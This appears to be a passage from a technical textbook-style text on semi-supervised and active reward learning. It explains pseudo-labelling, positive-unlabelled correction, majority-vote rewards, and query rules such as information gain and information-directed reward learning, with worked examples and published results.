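Semi-supervised reward learning also trains the predictor on the 900 unlabelled recordings, by adding a loss penalty that can be computed without true scores. Each version of this penalty relies on an assumption about how scores relate to what the recordings show. If the assumption is wrong, training on the unlabelled recordings can make the predictor worse.

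### What an unscored recording can add

Suppose the raters have labelled a table with six cups in the rack tidy and a table with one cup in the rack untidy. A predictor trained on only these two labels could put the line between tidy and untidy anywhere from one cup to six. In the unlabelled recordings, the arm nearly always finishes with at most one cup in the rack or with at least five. If similar tables tend to get the same score, the best place for the line is in the gap, at two to four cups.

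But if the raters want all six cups put away, the correct line runs between five and six cups, through the middle of a dense group. Training on the unlabelled recordings then moves the predictor's line away from the correct one.

Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, state the two assumptions behind this method. Under the smoothness assumption, inputs that lie close together in a region dense with data should get similar outputs. Under the clustering assumption, cases of the same class lie close together with clear gaps between classes, so the predictor's boundary should avoid dense regions. Inputs count as close when the network represents them similarly, and it may represent the run with the broken glass behind the rack almost the same way as a perfect one.

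### Pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, let the predictor supply its own pseudo-labels for comparisons between clips. Their program draws pairs of unlabelled clips from the agent's past behaviour and calculates P, the predicted probability that a rater would prefer the first clip. If either clip's probability of being preferred exceeds a threshold τ, the program records that clip as the winner. The loss is

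loss = loss(rater's pairs) + λ · loss(pseudo-labelled pairs with confidence above τ).

Park and colleagues set λ to 1, and τ to 0.99 for most tasks and 0.999 for three. Each training batch contained four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, because many unlabelled pairs fall below the threshold and drop out.

The threshold is based on the assumption that confident predictions are usually correct. It is also strict. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 requires the two clips' predicted totals to differ by at least log 99, or 4.6, and 0.999 requires a difference of 6.9. Pairs whose predicted totals are close never get a pseudo-label, although the predictor could learn the most from them.

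Training on a confident prediction also changes the predictor little. If P is 0.99 and the program records the first clip as the winner, the cross-entropy for that pair is only 0.01. To learn more from the pseudo-label, the predictor has to train on a different form of the pair.

### Consistency under altered inputs

Consistency training alters an input in a way that shouldn't change its label and penalises the predictor if its output changes. SURF crops each clip in time, keeping a shorter piece that starts at a random point. Both pieces in a pair have the same length because the predictor compares sums over steps. SURF takes the pseudo-label from the original pair and computes the loss on the shortened one. If P is 0.99 for the original pair and 0.80 for the shortened pair, the loss is 0.22, which training then reduces. SURF also crops the pairs that the rater has labelled, so one comparison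 provides many slightly different training examples.

Cropping assumes that the rater would still prefer the same clip after the cut. That is plausible for a walking robot, whose movements in one half-second resemble those in the next. It is less plausible when a single event decides the comparison. If a glass breaks in the last ten steps of a clip and the crop removes them, the predictor learns to assign lower reward to the harmless movements that came before.

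On one simulated robot task, agents trained with SURF succeeded almost every time after a few hundred comparisons. With the same number, agents trained with PEBBLE, the method Park and colleagues built on, succeeded about half the time. A program supplied the comparisons from the true reward without error, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when people make errors. The system also chose its queries by ensemble disagreement, which makes it active as well as semi-supervised.

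### When all the labelled episodes are successes

Sometimes the only labelled episodes are demonstrations, recordings of someone doing the task well. The unlabelled ones contain failures, attempts at other tasks and some successes that nobody has marked. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, studied this case with a method called ORIL. Its starting point is to label every step of a demonstration 1 and every step of an unlabelled episode 0:

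loss = (average of −log f(s) over demonstrations) + (average of −log(1 − f(s)) over unlabelled episodes).

Many of the zeros given to unlabelled episodes are wrong. If all the demonstrations end with a tidy table but only half of the unlabelled episodes do, the output that minimises the loss on the final pictures is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 for a tidy table and 0 for an untidy one. The value for a tidy table is too low, but the predictor is still useful because it ranks tidy tables above untidy ones. Memorisation is a more serious problem, because a large network can learn to recognise individual recordings and give 1 to the tidy tables in the demonstrations and 0 to identical tables in the unlabelled episodes.

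Positive-unlabelled learning corrects the loss for the successes hidden among the unlabelled data. Let π be their share. Let U be the average of −log(1 − f) over the unlabelled pictures and D the same average over the demonstrations. U mixes successes and failures in the proportions π and 1 − π, and the demonstrations can stand in for the hidden successes. The part of U that comes from failures is therefore U − πD, which gives the corrected loss

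loss = π · (average of −log f over demonstrations) + U − πD.

In the example, π is 0.5. For tidy tables, the penalties in U and πD cancel exactly, and the remaining term is lowest at an output of 1. For untidy tables, the best output is still 0.

The correction needs a value for π, which the designers usually have to guess. If they set it to 0.3 in the example, the best output for a tidy table falls to 0.6. If they set it above 0.5, the program subtracts more than the hidden successes contributed, and the network can lower the loss without limit by moving its output for tidy tables toward 1. Practical versions prevent this by keeping U − πD from falling below zero. The correction also assumes that the demonstrations resemble the other successes. If a human operator always fills the rack from left to right, a run that fills it from right to left still looks like a failure.

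To guard further against memorisation, Żołna and colleagues distorted the training images at random and trained the predictor on only half of the unlabelled episodes, although the policy learned from all of them. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm with 8,000 episodes per task, of which 161 to 298 served as demonstrations. The table gives the average true payoffs they report. In the "flat rewards" column, the policy trained directly on the ones and zeros, which a predictor that had memorised everything would also return.

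| Task | Imitating the demonstrations | Flat rewards | Predictor, no correction | Predictor with correction | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 180 | 302 | 303 | 305 | 325 |
| Insertion | 139 | 100 | 241 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 181 | 58 | 173 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 129 | 208 | 232 | 257 | 300 |

The correction added between 2 and 41 points. Żołna and colleagues write that the method comes close to training on true rewards. This is fair for the box but generous for the sliding task, where the method reached 69% of the score from training on true rewards.

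With the same 189 demonstrations of the insertion task, the score kept rising as the researchers added unlabelled episodes. The policy also learned from those episodes, so this doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better predictor. But when the researchers doubled the data for four other tasks by adding episodes from weak policies, the score held steady or rose on two of them and fell on the other two, by 13% for a swimming fish and by 27% for a running humanoid.

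### Step labels on a simulated robot arm

Several of the same researchers then compared different kinds of labels in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020). They used the same simulated arm and four tasks, again with about 8,000 episodes per task, half of them available for training the predictor. The true reward was 1 at each step where the task was solved and 0 otherwise. The labels came from the simulator, so they contained no human errors.

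In one set of experiments, the predictor had a label for every step of 16 to 47 successful episodes, depending on the task. The supervised version minimised the cross-entropy on those steps alone. The semi-supervised version also treated every unlabelled step as a zero:

loss = (cross-entropy on labelled steps) + (average of −log(1 − f(s)) over unlabelled steps).

Although the sampling rates in the paper imply that between a third and three quarters of all episodes were successes, zero was the correct reward for most steps even in those episodes. An episode ended 20 steps after the arm solved the task, so if the arm solved it at step 200, only about 20 of the 220 steps had a true reward of 1.

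Policies trained on the supervised predictor sometimes did no better than policies that only imitated demonstrations. When the predictor also learned from the unlabelled zeros, the policies did almost as well as those trained on true rewards. Konyushkova and colleagues then gave both versions of the predictor up to eight times as many step labels. The supervised version improved a lot but seldom caught up with the semi-supervised one, which did about as well with the original labels as with eight times as many.

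Few experiments compare the two methods this directly, but the supervised version's labelled episodes were all successes, so its training data included no run that went wrong from beginning to end. The unlabelled data did include such failures. A random sample of labelled episodes would have included some too, and the robot arm's raters could label such a sample. Konyushkova and colleagues didn't test whether the unlabelled data would still give an advantage in that case.

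### Guessing when a success began

In a second set of experiments, the predictor knew only that 181 to 371 episodes were successful, but not when the arm had solved the task. The flat labels of ORIL treat a demonstration as successful from its first step, when nothing has happened yet. The time-guided method that Konyushkova and colleagues proposed instead labels the steps of a successful episode 0 up to a fixed time t₀ and 1 after it. All unlabelled steps get 0. The loss has three parts:

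loss = (average of −log(1 − f(s)) over successful episodes up to t₀)
+ (average of −log f(s) over successful episodes after t₀)
+ (average of −log(1 − f(s)) over unlabelled episodes).

Suppose t₀ is step 900 of the tidying task. An arm that finishes at step 700 gets 200 incorrect labels of 0, and one that finishes at step 1,000 gets 100 incorrect labels of 1. The method assumes that these errors are scattered enough for the network to average them out, because a tidy table is labelled 1 more often than an untidy one.

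A second stage replaces these rough labels with better ones through cross-fitting. This is the idea that Zrnic and Candès used for residuals, applied here to training labels:

1. Split both the successful and the unlabelled episodes at random into halves A and B.
2. Train one predictor on each half with the time-guided labels.
3. Let predictor A score every step in half B, and predictor B every step in half A.
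4. Train new predictors on each half with these scores as labels, and repeat.

If g is the score that the other half's predictor gave to a step, the new predictor's loss for that step is

loss = −g · log f(s) − (1 − g) · log(1 − f(s)),

which is lowest when f(s) equals g. The scores can be any value between 0 and 1, so an uncertain step no longer needs a firm label. Unlabelled successes can now get high scores too.

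The data is split in half because a network that has memorised a wrong zero for a recording would predict that zero again. The predictor trained on the other half was not trained on that recording, so its prediction has to come from the recording's content. This works only if the two predictors make different mistakes, which is no more certain here than in an ensemble.

Imitation reached between a third and two thirds of the score obtained with true rewards. The ORIL predictor did much better than imitation. The refined time-guided predictor was among the best methods on all four tasks, and in several cases it scored close to what was obtained with true rewards. The refinement hardly changed the best policies but improved the worst ones, so a poor choice of t₀ or learning rate mattered less. Konyushkova and colleagues concluded that step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 known successes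 but help when there are only 20 to 50.

These counts exclude another 59 to 101 episodes per task, which the researchers labelled to choose between settings by measuring how well each predictor detected successful steps. Including them raises the total for the semi-supervised method with step labels from 16–47 episodes to 95–117, most of which were used to choose a model.

### Why imperfect predictors still gave useful policies

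In these experiments, predictors that scored very high at telling successful steps from others reliably led to good policies, but predictors with low scores led to both good and bad ones.

The likely reason is the offline algorithm, critic-regularised regression. It trains a critic, a network Q(s, a) that forecasts the future reward of taking action a in state s, and then imitates only those recorded actions that the critic prefers to the policy's own choice:

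policy loss = −log π(a|s) if Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)), and 0 otherwise.

Here, π stands for the policy. The predicted rewards affect the policy only through this yes-or-no decision. If the critic values the recorded action at 0.8 and the policy's own action at 0.6, the algorithm imitates the recorded one. If the predictor halved every reward, the values would be 0.4 and 0.3 and the decision would be the same. An error changes the policy only if it reverses the order of the two actions. Even then, the policy copies a recorded action.

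Konyushkova and colleagues also trained policies with D4PG, an algorithm that adjusts the policy towards the action with the highest value under the critic. With true rewards, it reached reasonable scores on two of the four tasks. With a learned reward, it failed completely on all four, while critic-regularised regression stayed close to its results with true rewards. The researchers' explanation, which they call intuitive and in need of further investigation, is that searching for the highest predicted value finds the predictor's errors. The same thing happened in the Atari games. Although they compared the algorithms on only one learned reward, the result suggests that a predictor can be good enough for one training algorithm and useless for another.

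### Inferring the goal from earlier successes

A robot may get rewards in the laboratory, where sensors track every object, but not in the homes where it later works. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) studied this situation and credited the problem to Christiano and to Amodei and colleagues. The direct solution, reward regression, fits a predictor to the laboratory rewards and uses it elsewhere. Finn and colleagues instead used inverse reinforcement learning, treating the agent's own good behaviour in the laboratory as a demonstration and inferring a reward that would explain it.

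Their method first trains a policy with the true reward in the labelled settings and records some of its episodes. It assumes that this policy produces an episode with a probability proportional to exp(payoff), so that better episodes are more common. It then looks for the reward function F that makes the recorded episodes most likely:

maximise Σ [F(τ) − log Z].

The sum runs over the recorded episodes, F(τ) is the predicted payoff of episode τ, and Z is the sum of exp(F) over all possible episodes. There are too many possible episodes to list, so the program estimates Z from samples, mainly of the agent's current behaviour in the unlabelled settings. Each update therefore raises the predicted payoff of the earlier successes and lowers that of the agent's current unlabelled attempts, which serve as examples of behaviour that still falls short. The policy then trains on the new reward, and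 the cycle repeats until the current attempts resemble the successes.

The table shows success rates across a range of easy and hard settings. In the first task, a point had to get round an obstacle higher than the one in the labelled setting. In the second, an arm of varying weight had to reach a target. In the third, a two-legged "half-cheetah" had to jump over a higher wall.

| Task | Labelled settings only | Reward regression | Inferred reward | True reward everywhere |
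|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In a fourth task, which used camera images, inferring the reward raised the success rate from 69% to 92%. Finn and colleagues claim an advantage over reward regression on all four tasks except the jump, where the gap was small. On the first two tasks in the table, regression did worse than ignoring the unlabelled settings.

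The inferred reward also beat the true one on those two tasks. Finn and colleagues suggest that it guides the agent step by step because it compares current attempts with successful ones, whereas the true reward may give less help along the way. The experiments therefore measure how useful the inferred reward was for training, not how accurately it predicted the true reward. The approach depends on the laboratory behaviour being good and on similar behaviour being right elsewhere. For example, if the laboratory contains no glasses, the recorded episodes don't show that breaking one is bad.

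### Zero rewards as missing labels

Li and colleagues apply pseudo-labels and consistency training to tasks with sparse rewards, where the agent sees its reward at every step but the reward is almost always zero. They treat the few non-zero steps as labelled and the many zero steps as unlabelled. The method adds rewards for steps that resemble rewarded ones, to give the agent more guidance. It doesn't recover missing labels, because a zero is the true reward in these tasks.

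Their predictor chooses from a list Z of the non-zero rewards the agent has received so far. One network estimates how likely each value on the list is from the current state and action, a second does the same from the next state, and the program averages the two estimates. If the most likely value has a probability above a threshold λ, the program replaces the zero reward with that value.

To train on the zero-reward steps, the program makes two altered versions of each state, one with a little noise added and one changed more strongly, for instance by blanking out part of it. The predictor's most likely value for the slightly altered version becomes the label for the strongly altered one. The loss counts only if the predictor is confident about both versions, so it can mainly correct cases where the predictor confidently gives them different values. SURF doesn't require confidence on its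 shortened clips, so it can also train on cases where the alteration makes the predictor unsure. In tests on the Atari game Venture, the best confidence thresholds were between 0.8 and 0.9, much lower than in SURF.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the method reached nearly twice the best score of a supervised alternative. But the researchers plotted the highest score so far, which can only go up and can be raised by a single lucky episode. Scores also varied widely in a separate test, where the best score in this game averaged 167 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 104.

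Li and colleagues also checked the clustering assumption in the game Hero. Steps with high estimated rewards formed a clearer group than steps with low ones. But the groups were based on the predictor's own estimates, so the test shows that the predictor sorts steps consistently, not that the game's true rewards form such groups.

### Majority votes in place of missing answers

To train a language model on mathematics questions with no known answer, Yang and colleagues have it attempt each question eight times and treat its most frequent answer as correct. Attempts that give this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. TraPO, the selective method mentioned in the first section, then determines which of these most frequent answers to trust.

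The decision is based on how the model's pass rate develops. In each epoch, or pass through the training questions, the program calculates

P = (attempts that give the reference answer) / (all attempts),

where the reference is the true answer for a labelled question and the majority answer for an unlabelled one. The pass rates of question q up to epoch t form a list, T_q = [P₁, P₂, …, P_t]. The program averages the lists of the labelled questions into a reference curve T̄ and calculates the cosine similarity

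similarity(q) = Σ P_j · T̄_j / √(Σ P_j² · Σ T̄_j²).

For the first few epochs, the model trains only on labelled questions. After that, it also trains on an unlabelled question if its similarity is in the top 10% or at least 0.5. The curves of the accepted questions then join the reference group. This assumes that the model learns questions with a correct majority answer the same way it learns labelled ones.

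The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, best label-free method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled + 3,000 unlabelled, all majority votes | 39.2% |
| 1,000 labelled + 3,000 unlabelled, rewards for confidence | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled + 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% |
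| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled + 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% |

Without selection, rewarding confidence helped only a little, and using every majority vote slightly lowered the score. With selection, a predictor trained on 1,000 labels did nearly as well as one trained on 4,000.

TraPO with 4,000 labels matched the average score of training on all 45,000, which is a strong result with 9% of the labels. Its average was 0.1 points higher, less than the variation between repeated runs. Yang and colleagues claim that it outperforms full training "on all benchmarks", but in their own results it did worse on two (24.3% against 25.1% on AIME 2024, and 60.0% against 62.0% on AMC) and tied on a third.

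The selection rule is more sensitive to its similarity threshold than the table shows. Accuracy was 41.9% with a threshold of 0.3, but 39.4% at 0.1 and 39.6% at 0.7. The wrong threshold therefore removes nearly all of the gain, and finding the right one takes additional labels.

It is also unclear why the rule works as well as it does. Suppose the reference curve is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6. A question on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time has the curve 1, 1, 1, and its similarity to the reference is 0.93, far above the threshold. Pass rates can't be negative, so only curves with a very different shape get a low value. The published formula should therefore select many questions that the model consistently gets wrong. Yet with the share of selected questions fixed at 30%, TraPO reached 41.8%, compared with 39.7% for random selection and 40.5% for the best confidence measure.

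### How wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

Suppose a language model gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its attempts at a question and the right one in the other 40%. The majority answer from nine attempts is then wrong 73% of the time. Training the model on that wrong answer makes it more common. Once it appears in 70% of attempts, the majority is wrong 90% of the time, and at 80% it is wrong 98% of the time. Each round of training makes the next mistake more likely, until the model always gives the wrong answer.

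The same process helps if the right answer starts at 60%. Majority voting amplifies whichever answer is ahead, so it improves the model on questions it mostly gets right and makes it worse on the others. Average accuracy can rise at first from gains on the first group, while errors in the second become harder to undo.

A reward predictor can reinforce its own mistakes in the same way. If it assigns a 99% probability to a rater preferring the clip with the glass hidden behind the rack, that pair passes SURF's confidence threshold, and training on the pseudo-label raises the probability further. The threshold filters out only low-confidence mistakes. An ensemble may not help either. If all its members train on the same pseudo-labels, their predictions will become more similar, and the uncertainty estimates from the previous section will shrink even though no rater has provided new evidence.

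True labels limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels when they cover the same mistake. For example, a few scored episodes with hidden glass would contradict the pseudo-labels in every training round. Labels on unrelated cases help less. When Yang and colleagues combined 1,000 labelled mathematics questions with 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects, one confidence-based method scored 38.6% in mathematics, compared with 39.2% without any labels.

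One warning sign is that confidence rises, with more unanimous majority answers or more pairs passing the threshold after each round, while the error on held-out true labels stays the same or grows. In a test with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, training without labels collapsed within a few dozen updates, whereas training with TraPO kept improving. The decline can also be slow, so a single check at the start of training isn't enough. Agreement between cross-fitted predictors can't replace true labels, because it also rises when both predictors learn the same mistake.

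The most direct test is to have raters score a random sample of the episodes or pairs whose pseudo-labels passed the confidence threshold, since only those enter the training data. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, as a threshold of 0.99 implies, three or more errors among 30 pairs would occur by chance only about once in 300 samples. Three errors are therefore a good reason to discard the pseudo-labels and refit the predictor from the raters' labels alone.

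## Choosing which steps or episodes to ask raters about

Active reward learning uses the predictor to help choose which recordings raters see next. The obvious method, choosing the recordings whose predicted rewards are most uncertain, can waste labels because some uncertainty remains however many labels raters provide, and some doesn't affect what the policy should do.

### The labelling loop

With a budget of 100 episode scores, the robot arm's designers could proceed like this:

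1. Raters score 20 episodes chosen at random.
2. The designers train an ensemble of predictors on these scores.
3. The ensemble predicts the payoff of every unlabelled episode, and a query rule (a formula for how useful each label would be) ranks them.
4. The program picks ten episodes: eight that rank highly and differ from one another, and two at random.
5. Raters score all ten. The eight join the training data, and the two random ones go into a test set.
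6. The designers refit the ensemble and train the policy, whose new episodes join the unlabelled ones.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out, here after eight rounds, or until no remaining question is worth its price.

The loop starts with random labels because an ensemble without any has no basis for a ranking.

The episodes chosen at random in later rounds are for testing the predictor. Its errors on deliberately chosen episodes are not representative, and correcting for this requires known selection probabilities. Random labels can also reveal mistakes the predictor makes confidently, which a rule based on uncertainty misses. If 5% of episodes contain a hidden glass, a random sample of 16 has a 56% chance of including at least one.

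Sixteen labels give only a rough estimate of the predictor's average error. With the residual variance of 0.09 from the earlier example, the standard error is 0.075. The labels also come from eight different versions of the policy. Designers who want a more reliable check have to hold out more labels from training.

### Entropy, disagreement and information gain

Suppose two predictors estimate the probability that the table is tidy at a given step. Both output 0.5 at step X, but at step Y one outputs 0.1 and the other 0.9.

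Entropy measures how unpredictable a yes-or-no answer is, in bits:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0 for a certain answer. With pᵢ for the estimate of predictor i and p̄ for the average estimate, three common query rules are

- entropy: H(p̄)
- disagreement: average of (pᵢ − p̄)²
- information gain: H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ).

The average estimate is 0.5 for both steps, so its entropy is 1 bit in both cases. For X, each predictor's own entropy is also 1 bit, and the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0. For Y, each predictor's own entropy is 0.47 bits, and the information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

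| Step | Predictions | Entropy | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

Suppose raters split evenly on whether a table with upside-down cups is tidy, and a second table has a teapot unfamiliar to the model. If the model's average estimate is 0.5 for both tables, they have the same entropy, because entropy depends only on that average. It therefore doesn't distinguish label noise from the model's ignorance. A loop that ranks tables by entropy could use its whole labelling budget on tables like the first. Half the labels would be "tidy" and half "not tidy", so the prediction would stay at 0.5 and similar tables would rank highest again in the next round.

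*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced the information gain rule under the name BALD, for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement". The score is how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which here means about which predictor is right. Before the label, the odds are even, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If a rater calls Y tidy, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the second predictor and 0.47 bits remain, so the label has removed 0.53 bits, the same as before. A label on X leaves the odds even and so removes no uncertainty.

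Disagreement is simpler to calculate than information gain and usually gives a similar ranking, but it ignores how noisy the answer will be. For example, if two predictors give a "tidy" label probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, the variance is the same as for 0.01 and 0.21. The information gain is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 bits for the second, because a "tidy" label is strong evidence against a predictor that gave it a probability of only 0.01.

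### Filling a batch with varied cases

Items are chosen in batches because raters work through several recordings at a time and refitting a large network after every label takes too long. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), programs that use the information gain rule usually pick the items with the highest individual scores. This treats the batch's score as the sum of those scores, which counts the same information more than once if the items are alike.

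Suppose four predictors give probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 that a rater will label a table with a teapot positive, and 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 for a table with a wine glass. One label on either kind of table gains 0.53 bits of information about which predictor is right. Labelling one table of each kind gains 1.06 bits, but labelling two teapot tables gains only 0.74, because the second label distinguishes between the same predictors as the first. *BatchBALD* therefore calculates the information gain of the whole batch at once.

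Experimental design, a much older branch of statistics, can choose varied recordings without estimating any probabilities. Let zⱼ be the features of recording j, and let H = νI + Σ zⱼzⱼᵀ be the matrix from the Bayesian last layer. D-optimal design chooses the recordings that maximise the determinant of H. Zhao and Jun (2026) explain in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that this minimises the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie. The related G-optimal design minimises the uncertainty of the least certain prediction.

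Adding one item changes the determinant by a simple factor:

det(H + zzᵀ) = det(H) · (1 + zᵀH⁻¹z).

The program can therefore build a batch one item at a time, each time taking the item with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z, which is the squared uncertainty σ² of the Bayesian last layer. Suppose ν is 1, teapots and wine glasses each have their own feature, and neither has any labels yet. The first teapot doubles the determinant. A second teapot would multiply it by only 1.5, but a wine glass would double it again, so the program picks a wine glass next. The program doesn't need the raters' answers to do this, so it can choose the whole batch in advance. For numerical scores with constant noise, the rule selects the same items as information gain.

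D-optimal design ranks recordings with unusual features highly, whether or not those features are relevant to the task. For example, if somebody unrelated to the task walks through the background of a few recordings, those recordings will rank highly.

### A better predictor everywhere is not the aim

Information gain has a similar weakness. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that learning about a model's parameters doesn't necessarily improve the predictions that matter. To improve those predictions, a query rule has to account for the inputs the model will be used on. In reinforcement learning, accurate predictions are useful only as far as they help produce a good policy.

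*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can make only four moves, and the items are a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one includes the apple and the other the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four items, but the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

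The expected payoff of a policy is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy earns it. If f₁ and f₂ are these frequencies for two policies, the difference in payoff is

G₁ − G₂ = Σ (f₁(s) − f₂(s)) · r(s).

A reward that both policies earn equally often does not affect the difference between their expected returns. If the uncertainties about the individual rewards are independent, with standard deviations σ(s), the variance of that difference is Σ (f₁(s) − f₂(s))² · σ(s)², where f₁(s) and f₂(s) are how often each policy earns the reward at s.

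Suppose the robot arm has a careful policy that moves one cup at a time and a fast one that moves two.

| Event | Uncertainty about its reward | Times per episode, careful | Times per episode, fast | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racking a cup | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knocking over a teapot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving a cup upside down | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Leaving a spoon behind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

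The predictor's uncertainty is greatest for the teapot, so designers who wanted it to be accurate everywhere would ask raters about that first. But the answer would not help them choose between the two policies, whereas asking how much raters mind an upside-down cup reduces the variance from 10 to 1. This holds only while these two policies are the serious candidates. Once training produces a policy that does knock over teapots, the designers will need the teapot label.

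### Daniel and colleagues: a robot hand that asks for ratings

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) had a real robot learn to grasp a box with few human ratings. The box was filled with metal bars, and the robot had a five-fingered hand and no camera. The reward predictor's only input was the forces at the fingertips. The predictor was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every prediction, where σ grows with distance from the labelled cases.

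After each round of 15 grasps, the program ranked all the grasps so far by their probability of improvement:

score = Φ((μ − best − ξ)/σ).

Here "best" is the value of the best grasp rated so far, ξ is a small margin, and Φ turns the result into a probability under the normal distribution. The rule favours grasps that might be very good. If the top-ranked grasp already had a rating, the program requested no more ratings in that round. Otherwise, it requested one only if σ was more than λ times the estimated noise in the person's ratings. For each request, the robot repeated the grasp and the person rated it between −1,000 and 1,000.

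In simulation, a program added noise with a standard deviation of 20 to the true reward. With λ = 1.5, the robot would ask only about attempts whose predicted rating was uncertain by more than 30. Raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 cut the number of questions by about half and moderately affected performance. With a λ ten times as large, the simulated robot didn't learn the task.

The real robot learned to grasp the box in all three trials of 150 grasps each, with a person rating 6, 12 and 27 of the grasps (4% to 18%). In the third trial, a thumb joint broke after about 80 grasps. The robot's old technique no longer worked, and as it tried others, the forces on its fingertips moved outside the ranges in the predictor's training data. This raised σ and triggered a burst of rating requests. With a hand-written reward based on the same forces, the robot also learned to grasp reliably in two of three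 trials, but it did not keep the box in its original orientation. Using only the ratings from the first trial, the robot then learned to pick up a wooden pestle.

Three trials are a small sample, and the raters were the researchers. The task also suited the method, because a few forces are far easier to model than camera images.

A year later, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, replaced the probability of improvement with a direct measure of the effect on the policy, called expected policy divergence. For each candidate episode, the program does the following:

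1. It assumes a rating somewhat above or below the prediction.
2. It refits the predictor with this imagined rating and calculates the next policy.
3. It compares the result with the next policy it would get without the rating.
4. It averages the difference over the imagined ratings, and asks the person only if the average exceeds a threshold κ.

The difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions over the robot's control settings. On a simulated arm with five joints, the new rule reached similar rewards with fewer questions in total. The older rule kept triggering questions after the policy had settled because it does not take the policy into account.

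### Information-directed reward learning

A label that changes the policy a lot doesn't necessarily improve it. Lindner and colleagues proposed to ask instead about whatever distinguishes the policies that might be the best. Their method, information-directed reward learning, repeats these steps:

1. Draw several reward functions that are plausible given the labels so far, and train a policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
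2. Find the two candidates whose difference in payoff, G₁ − G₂, is most uncertain.
3. Choose the question whose answer is expected to reduce this uncertainty most.
4. Ask it, and update the reward predictor.

For a Gaussian process, steps 2 and 3 can be solved exactly. The program picks the two policies with the largest variance of G₁ − G₂, then the question whose answer would leave that variance smallest. It can ask raters to score single steps, score clips, or make comparisons. Because the method is based on the size of the difference, it doesn't use labels to distinguish two policies that are about equally good.

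Lindner and colleagues tested it in simulation, where a program used the true reward to answer all the questions. In one experiment, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table shows the payoff lost after 20 clip scores, compared with training on the true reward.

| How the program chose its questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
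| Information-directed, new candidates after every question | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information-directed, candidates updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| Information-directed, candidates chosen once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing the questions that would give the most information about the reward did slightly worse than choosing questions at random. The information-directed method did far better than either, although its reward predictor was not necessarily more accurate overall. Its first questions were about clips near the starting position, and later ones were about clips further along the corridor as the policy learned to walk. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor from the beginning. As with the teapot, updating the candidate policies matters a great deal because the old ones stop being worth comparing.

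A run with frequent updates took about 40 hours of computing time, compared with two or three for the simpler rules. The extra time is worthwhile when a label requires a three-hour inspection, but probably not when labelling takes four seconds.

The results were less clear with neural networks. On eight standard simulated robots, with 1,400 comparisons each, a simplified version of the information-directed method did better than random questions on average but worse on a few robots, including the running half-cheetah. The method could ask about clips from its candidate policies as well as from the current one. This wider choice usually helped, and it accounted for some of the advantage.

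Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor trained this way may not transfer to other environments. For example, a robot arm moved to a kitchen may have to handle teapots, and the predictor will lack any labels for this that it skipped during training.

### "Which Rewards Matter?": choosing labels without a predictor

Chaudhari and colleagues used no reward predictor. They worked with stored recordings of small tasks that have a limited number of distinct states. Labelling a state reveals its reward wherever it occurs in the recordings, and unlabelled states get a pessimistic reward such as zero. An ordinary algorithm then trains a policy on this data. Since a label provides no information about similar states, the problem is only to choose the set of states whose labels lead to the best policy.

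Several simple rules can decide which states to label. One favours the states that occur most often in the recordings, and another gives every state an equal chance of being chosen. An "on-policy" version of the first rule adds one state at a time, favouring those that the latest policy visits. A "guided" rule starts with often-visited states and gradually shifts to states that lead to the one with the highest estimated value. The table compares the rules' average payoffs when half of the states are labelled, and also shows the payoff with the best possible choice of states.

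| Task | Equal probability | Often visited | Visited by latest policy | Guided | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
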